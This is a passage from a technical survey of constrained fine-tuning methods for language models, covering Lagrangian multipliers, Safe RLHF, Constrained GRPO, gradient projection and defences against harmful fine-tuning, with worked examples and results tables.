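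If 10% of responses are unacceptable and the limit is 1%, the odds of an unacceptable response must fall from 1:9 to 1:99. This is a factor of 11, so $\lambda$ is ln 11, or about 2.4. The divergence from the original policy is 0.01 ln 0.1 + 0.99 ln 1.1, or 0.071 nats. A complete ban gives the original policy conditioned on an acceptable response. Every acceptable response becomes 1/0.9 times as likely, and the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats.

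| Multiplier | Unacceptable responses | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.061 |
| ln 11, about 2.4 | 1% | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.095 |
| No finite value | 0 | 0.105 |

Training with finite multipliers can approach a ban but not reach it, because tilting the model's distribution makes banned responses less likely without reducing their probability to zero.

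When the limit applies to an average over prompts, all prompts share one multiplier. Suppose a model responds unacceptably 91% of the time to a tenth of its prompts and 1% of the time to the rest, so the average is again 10%. Bringing the average down to 1% now takes a multiplier of about 4.5. The model then still responds unacceptably to the risky prompts about 10% of the time, and almost never to the others.

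### Sampling the target and training towards it

Sampling from the tilted policy is easy. To meet the 1% limit, a sampler generates a response, keeps it if it is acceptable, keeps it with probability 1/11 if it is not, and otherwise tries again. This takes 1.1 attempts per reply on average and requires a check on every reply for as long as the model is in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method that leaves the weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

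Building the target into the weights is harder, because the model chooses each token before the response exists. To follow a ban, its next-token probabilities would have to be

$$q(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the text so far. Suppose the model opens with "Sorry", "Well" and "Sure" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reply turns out unacceptable in 0%, 10% and 80% of those cases. The target probabilities are then 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. To reproduce them, the network has to learn how often each opening leads to trouble, and the same for every later token. Nobody can compute those chances directly, so training estimates them from sampled responses. As the model improves, violations become rare and the estimates become noisier.

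### Safe RLHF and the training loop

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to training on human feedback in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so an annotator who gives a single ranking has to decide which matters more. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

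The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The cost model's loss compares each response with an imaginary response that has zero cost and sits on the boundary between safe and harmful. This trains the model to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every possible response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the expected cost instead. The training loop alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

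1. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the two models score them.
2. PPO updates the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. The multiplier rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

Researchers call this a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. It divides the combined reward and cost terms by $1 + \lambda$, so a large multiplier shifts weight from reward to cost without making the whole update larger. It also updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, and estimates the expected cost with a moving average over batches.

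Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant model. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attack prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also report that the adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighted sum.

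Limiting the average of a cost score is weaker than limiting how often harm occurs. Three responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −1.25, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one of the four responses is harmful. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, the training loop also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit.

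### Combining rewards and costs in GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, score each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so a threshold of 0.01 means a violation rate of 1%. Their main finding concerns whether to combine reward and costs before applying GRPO's normalisation, or to normalise each one separately and then combine the resulting advantages.

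Combining the reward and costs before normalising them distorts the multipliers. The effective weight on a cost becomes its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. If 1 response in 16 breaks a limit, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.24, so with a reward whose standard deviation is 2.4 and the same multiplier on both, the cost has a tenth of the reward's influence. Changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, and therefore the weight on every other term.

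Normalising first removes this distortion but changes the objective, because the penalty for a violation then depends on how rare violations are in its group. In a group of 16 responses, a lone violation gets a normalised cost of 3.9, while eight violations get a cost of 1 each. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original constrained objective exactly.

The first comparison of the two orders used a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while touching lava or running its battery low at most 1% of the time. Combining first pushed the rates of both behaviours close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first was more stable across five runs and let both rates rise towards the permitted 1%, as a constraint should.

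The larger test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans routes for a car. The constraints required 99% of plans to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault, 99% to stay within the drivable area and 99% to go in the correct direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays on drivable area, real scenes |
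|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| GRPO, no reward after a violation | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

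Every method with adaptive multipliers beat every method with fixed weights. Withholding all reward after a violation did worse than the adaptive methods because a plan with one fault received no more reward than a plan with several. But Constrained GRPO missed its targets on the test scenes. In real scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time and stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time, against a target of 99% for each.

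The fixed-weight results also come from only two sets of weights, both of which made the starting model worse. Girgis and colleagues do not report a run with the weights fixed at the adaptive run's final values. Such a run would separate the benefit of finding good weights from the benefit of changing them during training.

On grade-school mathematics, Constrained GRPO rewarded short answers and treated correctness and proper formatting as constraints. The comparison method, GDPO, also normalises each signal separately but uses weights chosen by the developer. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens and were correct 77% of the time, while Constrained GRPO's averaged 257 tokens and were correct 89% of the time. At 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO was correct 63% of the time and Constrained GRPO 71%. With fixed weights, the model could become less accurate in order to give shorter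 answers, and the correctness constraint largely prevented this.

### System prompts as constraints

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user's request. A system prompt may forbid direct answers, for example, while the user asks for one. HIPO maximises the response's usefulness to the user while requiring average compliance with the system prompt to be at least 0.7. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores compliance and usefulness from 0 to 1, using separate queries so that neither score affects the other.

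They trained on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts and tested on 200, with conflicts in half the pairs. The table gives compliance and then usefulness on the conflicting pairs:

| Training method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.41 | 0.63, 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.57, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.37 | 0.64, 0.31 |
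| Reward for compliance only | 0.75, 0.22 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.85, 0.21 |
| Reward for usefulness only | 0.49, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.77 | 0.50, 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70, 0.47 | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.56 |

HIPO met the compliance threshold almost exactly and improved usefulness within that constraint. A Phi-3 model scored only 0.68 on conflicting pairs but 0.74 on the others, so it met the threshold on average but missed it on the conflicting pairs, where compliance mattered most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HIPO enforces compliance only in expectation.

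Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that the training did not cover. With a safety-oriented system prompt, the smallest Qwen model complied with 22.6% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak test set after HIPO, down from 30.6% before. It refused 8.6% of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% before HIPO and 28.1% after supervised fine-tuning. General knowledge barely changed.

The experiment shows that the loop can reach a chosen threshold, but not that an adaptive multiplier beats a fixed one, because the only reinforcement learning baselines leave out one of the two scores.

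### A budget for response length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models to solve mathematics problems within an average number of tokens. Length is not a safety behaviour, but it is easy to measure without error, which makes it a good test of the loop itself. The table shows results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, averaged over four sets of problems:

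| Training method | Correct first answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| L1-Max, a hand-designed length reward | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune, repeated shortening | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The adaptive multiplier gave more correct answers than the fixed penalty while using a quarter fewer tokens. On a second model, LACONIC scored 44.6% with 2,914 tokens, and the fixed penalty scored 43.6% with 4,382. The table includes only one strength of fixed penalty, so part of the gap may come from a poorly chosen coefficient. Even so, LACONIC worked with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens without any change to its other settings.

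The choice of cost mattered as much as the multiplier. The textbook cost is $(L - B)/B$ for a response of length $L$ and a budget $B$. Whenever the multiplier is above zero, this cost rewards shortening a response, even one already within budget. With a budget of 1,500, responses collapsed early in training to a few degenerate tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore set the cost to zero for any response within budget, but still used the ordinary average length to update the multiplier.

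The multiplier is also capped, because a high enough multiplier could let a short wrong answer outscore a long correct one. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, so for a budget of 2,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, a multiplier below 1 prevents this. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, however, the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

During training, average length settled near the budget. On the test problems, where responses could be eight times as long, average length exceeded the budget at every setting, reaching 1,643 tokens for a budget of 1,000 and 2,119 for a budget of 1,500. LACONIC also combines reward and cost before normalising, which Girgis and colleagues advise against. That order can evidently work when there is only one constraint and its cost is on a similar scale to the reward.

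### Oscillation and impossible limits

The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so the loop can overshoot. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate this with two responses in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. One earns 1 point but may appear at most 30% of the time, and the correct multiplier is 1. While the multiplier is below 1, training pushes the response past 30%, and the multiplier climbs until the rate is back at 30%. By then the multiplier is well above 1, so the rate falls far below the limit and the cycle starts again.

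In the simplest problems of this kind, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size in suitable units. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. The average of the policies from all the steps still approaches the solution, but developers deploy the last one.

An optimistic update extrapolates the trend. If $g_t$ is the latest measurement of how far the cost exceeds its limit, it adjusts the multiplier using $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of $g_t$. Suppose the violation rate exceeds its limit by 4 percentage points in one batch and 2 in the next. The ordinary rule keeps raising the multiplier, but the optimistic rule gives 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the multiplier stops rising before the rate reaches the limit.

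Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier, the last policy converges to the optimum when training works directly on response distributions. When training adjusts network weights instead, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, and they need further assumptions to do so. They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The model trained with optimistic updates met the safety limit, and the one trained with ordinary updates ended up less safe. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, so the gain at normal settings may be smaller.

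These proofs assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. A single limit on harm easily meets this condition, because a model that refuses everything causes no harm. Adding a limit on refusals may leave no policy that satisfies both. The multipliers then keep rising, and the reward loses its influence on training. Something similar happened in the driving experiment when Girgis and colleagues combined rewards first. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet the model still missed the target. The cause there was the distorted weighting and not necessarily an impossible limit, so a developer cannot tell from a rising multiplier alone which problem to fix.

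*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. In principle this can work if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. Any weight above the correct multiplier then gives the same solution as the constraint, at least when optimising over response distributions. In the "Sure" example, a penalty of 1,000 for each unit of probability above 0.15 leaves the best policy at exactly 0.15. A fixed weight on every violation, like those in the driving experiment, does not have this property.

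### Finding the multiplier without a loop

The exponential form of the solution also allows training on a fixed dataset. Constrained DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), keeps the loop but replaces reinforcement learning with DPO. It trains on a weighted combination of helpfulness and safety, and must train again each time it adjusts the multiplier.

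Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) split the problem into two steps in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. The constrained optimum is proportional to $\pi_r\,e^{\lambda g/\beta}$, where $\pi_r$ is the model trained for helpfulness alone and $g$ is a safety score. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then run DPO on safety comparisons with $\pi_r$ as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ as the coefficient. The method, SACPO, can use different data and algorithms for the two steps.

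Two rounds of DPO, starting from the same Alpaca model as Safe RLHF, produced a model that GPT-4 rated as more helpful and more harmless than the Safe RLHF models. GPT-4 rated helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 adversarial ones. In early tests that used the same prompts for both, it had rated cautious models as more helpful than people did.

The order of the two steps makes no difference in theory, and the results were usually similar in practice. But with the strongest safety weighting, starting with safety gave a noticeably different model. Replacing DPO with another algorithm, KTO, in the safety step made the results much worse.

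Wachi and colleagues considered measurements of a language model's safety too noisy for adjusting the multiplier during training, so for SACPO they trained models at several fixed values of $\beta/\lambda$ and compared them. A variant that takes less compute trains one model with too much emphasis on safety and averages its parameters with those of the helpful model in different proportions. Both methods produce models with different trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, and the developer still has to test which ones meet the limit.

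Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multiplier before training. For any $\lambda$, the best value of the objective with the constraint term added has a closed form, the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\frac{r(y) + \lambda\,(d - c(y))}{\beta}\right]$$

With many prompts, $D$ is the average of this expression over them. $D$ is convex, and the non-negative $\lambda$ that minimises it is the correct multiplier. For the 10% example, with no reward and $\beta = 1$, $D$ is $\ln(0.9 + 0.1e^{-\lambda}) + 0.01\lambda$. Its minimum is at $\lambda = \ln 11$, where it equals −0.071, the negative of the projection's KL divergence.

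The expectation uses only responses from the reference policy, so a developer can sample and score them once and then quickly solve the problem for any limit. Huang and colleagues illustrated this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The model then needs only one round of ordinary training, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.

The calculation gives the multiplier for the ideal policy, but Li and colleagues object that a real network may not reach that policy, so the trained model may miss the limit. A loop can correct this error because it measures the model during training, while the one-shot method gets no feedback after it sets the multiplier.

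### The search for the closest safe distribution

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, describe Lagrangian training as a game between the policy and a target distribution. The target is the projection of the policy's current answer distribution onto the acceptable region, and the policy trains to imitate it. For limits on an expected cost $c$, the target is the exponential tilt $q \propto \pi\,e^{-\lambda c}$, so imitating it amounts to training with a reward of $-\lambda c$. In this account, the multiplier $\lambda$ specifies the closest safe distribution to the current policy, and updating $\lambda$ moves the target.

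This explains why a loop that never computes a projection can still approach one, but it does not show that the loop reaches it. Mohri and colleagues tested their framework on making answers consistent, not on safety limits. The safety algorithm they propose has a problem that the analysis by Girgis and colleagues would predict. It multiplies the cost by $\lambda$ and then divides the result by its standard deviation. With a single constraint, $\lambda$ cancels, so multipliers of 0.1 and 10 give practically the same update.

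### Limits alongside the other restraints

Most of these systems keep the older restraints and add behavioural limits to them. Safe RLHF has a KL penalty, HIPO and LACONIC combine a KL penalty with clipping, and Li and colleagues use PPO's clipping in their experiments.

The older restraints still serve purposes that an explicit limit cannot. Clipping helps keep both cost and reward estimates reliable, and the KL penalty discourages failures that no constraint covers. The penalty also makes the training loop more stable, because with it there is a single best policy for each value of the multiplier.

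The experiments therefore support using explicit limits alongside a KL penalty and clipping. They do not test the stronger position that fine-tuning may change the model in any way the limits allow.

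## Projecting each gradient step to respect a safety limit

Projection corrects each weight update during training, whereas an adaptive Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has broken its limit. Nobody can write down the boundary of the whole acceptable region, but it is nearly flat close to the current weights, and treating it as flat there reduces the projection to one line of arithmetic.

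Write the limit as $g(\theta) \le 0$, where $g$ measures how far a model with weights $\theta$ is over the limit. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$g(\theta + \Delta) \approx g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\Delta$$

The changes that keep the right-hand side at or below zero form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. While the model is within the limit, $-g(\theta)$ is the slack that one step may use up.

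Suppose a model has two weights, fine-tuning would change them by (1, 1), the gradient of $g$ is (1, 0) and the slack is 0.3. The ordinary step would raise $g$ by 1, which exceeds the slack. The nearest permitted step is (0.3, 1), which shortens the movement in the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. If the model were already over the limit by 0.2, the nearest permitted step would be (−0.2, 1), which moves it back toward the limit.

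### CPO and PCPO

This approach comes from research on robots that must behave safely while they learn. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) added a linearised cost limit to TRPO's step. Among the weight changes that lie inside both the trust region and the half-space defined by the cost limit, its algorithm, CPO, picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch for each update. A line search then shortens the step until estimates from the batch satisfy both limits.

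Achiam and colleagues also proved how far one update can overshoot a limit $d$ on the expected cost $J_C$:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the KL limit, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the overshoot can reach 140 times $\epsilon_C$. Like TRPO's bound, this one shows why shorter steps are safer, but it is too loose to guarantee that the steps people take in practice are safe.

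In simulation, a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower area. The point mass and the four-legged robot also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. CPO kept costs close to the limit in every test. A method with an adaptive multiplier usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or undershot it during training. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

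CPO has no valid step when the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring it back. It then ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with an algorithm called PCPO, which first takes TRPO's reward step and then projects the result onto the half-space. The projection exists even when the policy is far over the limit, so the robot can keep learning its task while it recovers.

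The drawback of this simpler update, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, is that PCPO takes the limit into account only after the reward step. In the two-weight example, suppose the trust region allows any step up to the length of (1, 1). CPO would choose (0.3, 1.38), using the remaining length to move the second weight further, while PCPO would stop at (0.3, 1).

Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward across four tasks, two of them in traffic control. When they compared two distance measures for the projection, straight-line distance between weights gave fewer violations, and KL divergence gave steadier gains in reward. The language-model methods below use straight-line distance, which does not require the Fisher information matrix.

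### Limiting how many safety examples degrade

Entesari and Fazlyab apply the half-space correction to supervised fine-tuning. They start with a set of prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, they measure how much less likely the safe answer has become since fine-tuning began:

$$\Delta_i = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An example fails if $\Delta_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Their main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, so an example fails when its safe answer has lost more than about 10% of its original probability. At most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may fail, and they set $\alpha$ to 5%. This kind of limit on how often something happens is called a chance constraint.

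Limiting the average of $\Delta_i$ would let improvements on some examples cancel failures on others, as with the average cost in Safe RLHF, although it would be simpler. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that an average limit can allow failures even when no example improves. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples degrades by slightly more than $\tau$ and the rest are unchanged, the average is only slightly above $\alpha\tau$, so any average limit higher than $\alpha\tau$ permits this. For example, an average limit of 0.04 allows 30% of examples to degrade by 0.13, because 0.3 × 0.13 is 0.039.

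By Markov's inequality, if the average degradation is at most $\alpha\tau$, counting improvements as zero, then at most a fraction $\alpha$ of examples can degrade by more than $\tau$. A strict enough limit on this average therefore controls how often failures occur.

A count of failures jumps from one value to the next, so it gives training no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each failure's 0 or 1 with a ramp that is never lower:

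$$\phi(\Delta_i) = \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\; 0\big), \qquad g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(\Delta_i) - \alpha$$

With their settings of $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the ramp simplifies to 10 times the degradation, or zero for an improvement:

| Degradation | Counts as a failure | Value on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
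| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The constraint in the main experiments therefore requires the average degradation, with improvements counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. This limit equals $\alpha\tau$, so the method controls the failure rate by limiting an average. That can be much stricter than limiting the failure count, since one badly degraded example can add as much to the average as nine mild ones. The slope of the ramp is the same for every degraded example, so the correction does not concentrate on the worst cases. An exponential curve, which the paper also describes, would give those cases more weight.

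Limiting every response individually would be stricter still, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects this because training would then depend on the worst violation, which makes optimisation brittle. Allowing a small share of failures avoids this problem.

### The corrected step

Let $u$ be the ordinary fine-tuning direction. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

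$$\nabla g^{\top} d \le -\kappa\, g$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number called the barrier gain. The solution is

$$d = u - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\nabla g^{\top}u + \kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

In the two-weight example, $u$ is (1, 1), $\nabla g$ is (1, 0) and the allowed increase $-\kappa g$ is 0.3. Then $\lambda$ = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and $d$ = (1, 1) − 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 1). When the ordinary direction $u$ already meets the condition, $\lambda$ is zero and $d$ equals $u$.

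The condition comes from control theory, where it describes a system that moves continuously. As the weights approach the boundary, the permitted rate of increase in $g$ shrinks to zero, so the weights never cross it. Real training instead takes steps of $\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to $1/\eta$. Multiplying the condition by $\eta$ then gives

$$g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^{\top}(\eta d) \le 0$$

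which is the half-space of steps that satisfy the linearised limit. Because $d$ is the permitted direction closest to $u$, the new weights are also the permitted weights closest to where the ordinary step would have ended. The update is therefore the same as taking an ordinary step and projecting it, as PCPO does with straight-line distance. With half that gain, a step could use only half of the slack, and it would correct only half of any violation.

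*SPARD* linearises the limit after the ordinary step, so its correction starts from the safety loss that the step produced. It also caps the size of the correction. Without a cap, a model whose safety loss is 0.1 over the limit and has a gradient of length 0.01 would have to move a distance of 10, far beyond where the linear estimate is reliable. The cap prevents such jumps but can leave the model over the limit.

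The choice of safety examples also matters because it determines where the half-space lies. In a *SPARD* experiment that fine-tuned a model on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, attacks on the model succeeded 68.8% of the time when the safety examples were unlike the fine-tuning data, and 11.4% when they were fairly similar. The rate rose to 16.6% when the safety examples were so similar to the data that they covered only a narrow range of harms.

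### Fine-tuning with half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen 3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. They first trained each model on 5,000 prompts with safe answers, which later served as the safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from a task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The tasks were labelling the sentiment of sentences, sorting news by topic, and school mathematics. All methods trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights. After 20 passes over the data, they used a classifier to judge the models' responses to 700 other harmful prompts.

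With the chance constraint, the rate of harmful responses ended within one percentage point of its level before fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. Of the seven other defences in the comparison, five let it rise by about 4 points or more every time. The other two, SafeLoRA and AsFT, restrict updates to chosen directions and never let it rise by more than 2.4 points. The table gives harmful responses and then task accuracy, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

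| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | AsFT | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, sentiment | 35.0, 94.0 | 54.6, 97.3 | 36.3, 95.2 | 37.1, 95.2 | 34.0, 95.7 |
| Qwen 9B, sentiment | 54.6, 98.0 | 67.0, 98.0 | 53.1, 96.7 | 52.9, 97.2 | 53.9, 95.7 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 78.6, 83.0 | 91.0, 99.5 | 79.4, 87.8 | 80.0, 98.2 | 77.6, 98.5 |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 35.0, 17.0 | 63.7, 63.3 | 35.8, 13.5 | 34.8, 13.8 | 36.0, 26.7 |
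| Qwen 9B, mathematics | 54.6, 25.0 | 68.1, 30.0 | 50.1, 25.8 | 52.9, 23.5 | 54.8, 32.5 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 78.6, 17.5 | 89.4, 35.5 | 77.8, 17.3 | 79.6, 20.5 | 79.4, 26.8 |

The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly on sentiment and news. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model trained with the constraint was less than half as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning, but about twice as accurate as with the two other methods that kept harm down. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

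The initial round of safety training had raised the Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the larger Qwen model's from 43.4% to 54.6%. Making these safe answers more likely evidently does not always make a model less harmful, and the constraint also relies on how likely the model is to give them.

This weakness was clearer when Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the tests from safer starting models, which they produced with the first stage of another defence, Antibody. These models gave harmful responses to 20%, 22% and 43% of the prompts. This time the rate rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations, despite the correction. They suggest that the likelihood of safe answers does not fully capture the extra safety, and that a safer starting model may need a smaller $\tau$, which they did not tune. The correction still did better than Antibody's own fine-tuning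 stage on mathematics for all three models, but it did worse on the other two tasks.

Another experiment varied the settings for the smaller Qwen model on the sentiment task. With the permitted share of failures $\alpha$ set to 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the rate of harmful responses was 31.3%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 31.4%, respectively. As $\tau$ rose from 0 to 0.2, the rate stayed between 31.1% and 35.0%. The method is therefore easy to tune, but a developer cannot choose a harm rate by choosing $\alpha$. A gentler ramp with $\beta = 1$ gave 30.3%. That setting gives an unchanged example a value of 0.9, so the constraint can hold only if safe answers become more likely, by at least 0.85 nats on average. This requires further safety training as well as preserving the model's existing safety.

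They also solved the same constrained problem with an adaptive multiplier. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model gave harmful responses to 38.0% of prompts with the multiplier and 30.3% with the step-by-step correction. The rates were 34.6% and 32.4% respectively on news, and 31.1% and 31.7% on sentiment. The two methods' accuracy stayed within 2 points of each other on all three tasks. The paper gives no spread for these figures, and harm rates on mathematics varied by several points between runs in the main experiment, so the advantage of the step-by-step correction is uncertain.

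### SafeGrad

A simpler rule forbids any step that would raise the safety loss, even when the model is well within the safety limit. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) arrived at this rule in *SafeGrad* by comparing the gradient of the fine-tuning task with that of a safety loss. On harmless data the two were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.02. The cosine fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. When the cosine is negative, a gradient step that lowers the task loss will raise the safety loss.

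When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ and then adds the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ with a weight $\rho$:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

In the two-weight example, removing the conflict turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the added safety step, with $\rho = 1$, turns that into (−1, 1). SafeGrad therefore combines a projection with a penalty, and the developer never states how much harm is acceptable. At a cosine of −0.16, the projection shortens the task gradient by only 1.3%, which helps explain why accuracy barely suffers.

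The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model to the current one, measured only on safety prompts. It compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, so each prompt carries more information than a single written refusal. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad's rate of harmful responses was 4.6% using this loss, compared with 31.5% when training on written refusals instead.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on sentiment data in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. With SafeGrad, 3.3% to 4.4% of the model's responses were harmful, compared with 35% to 54% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Results were similar for Llama and Qwen models. The main ablations vary the safety loss, the number of examples and $\rho$, but all of them keep the projection, so they do not show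 how much it helps beyond using the KL loss alone.

SafeGrad did less well in the tests by Entesari and Fazlyab, which used more harmful data and twice as many passes over it. The rate of harmful responses rose by 4 to 15 points. But two of the three models were more accurate on mathematics with SafeGrad than with the chance constraint. When half the data was harmful, the smaller Qwen model reached 54.2% with SafeGrad and 26.7% with the chance constraint, and the Llama model reached 35.8% and 26.8%. The larger Qwen model did about equally well with either. When 5% of the data was harmful, the smaller Qwen model reached 62.3% with SafeGrad and 39.5% with the chance constraint. Its harm rates were 41.5% and 38.6%, both up from the 35.0% it started with. The better method here depends on whether the developer can accept 3 more points of harm for 23 more points of accuracy.

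### Finite steps and SCPO

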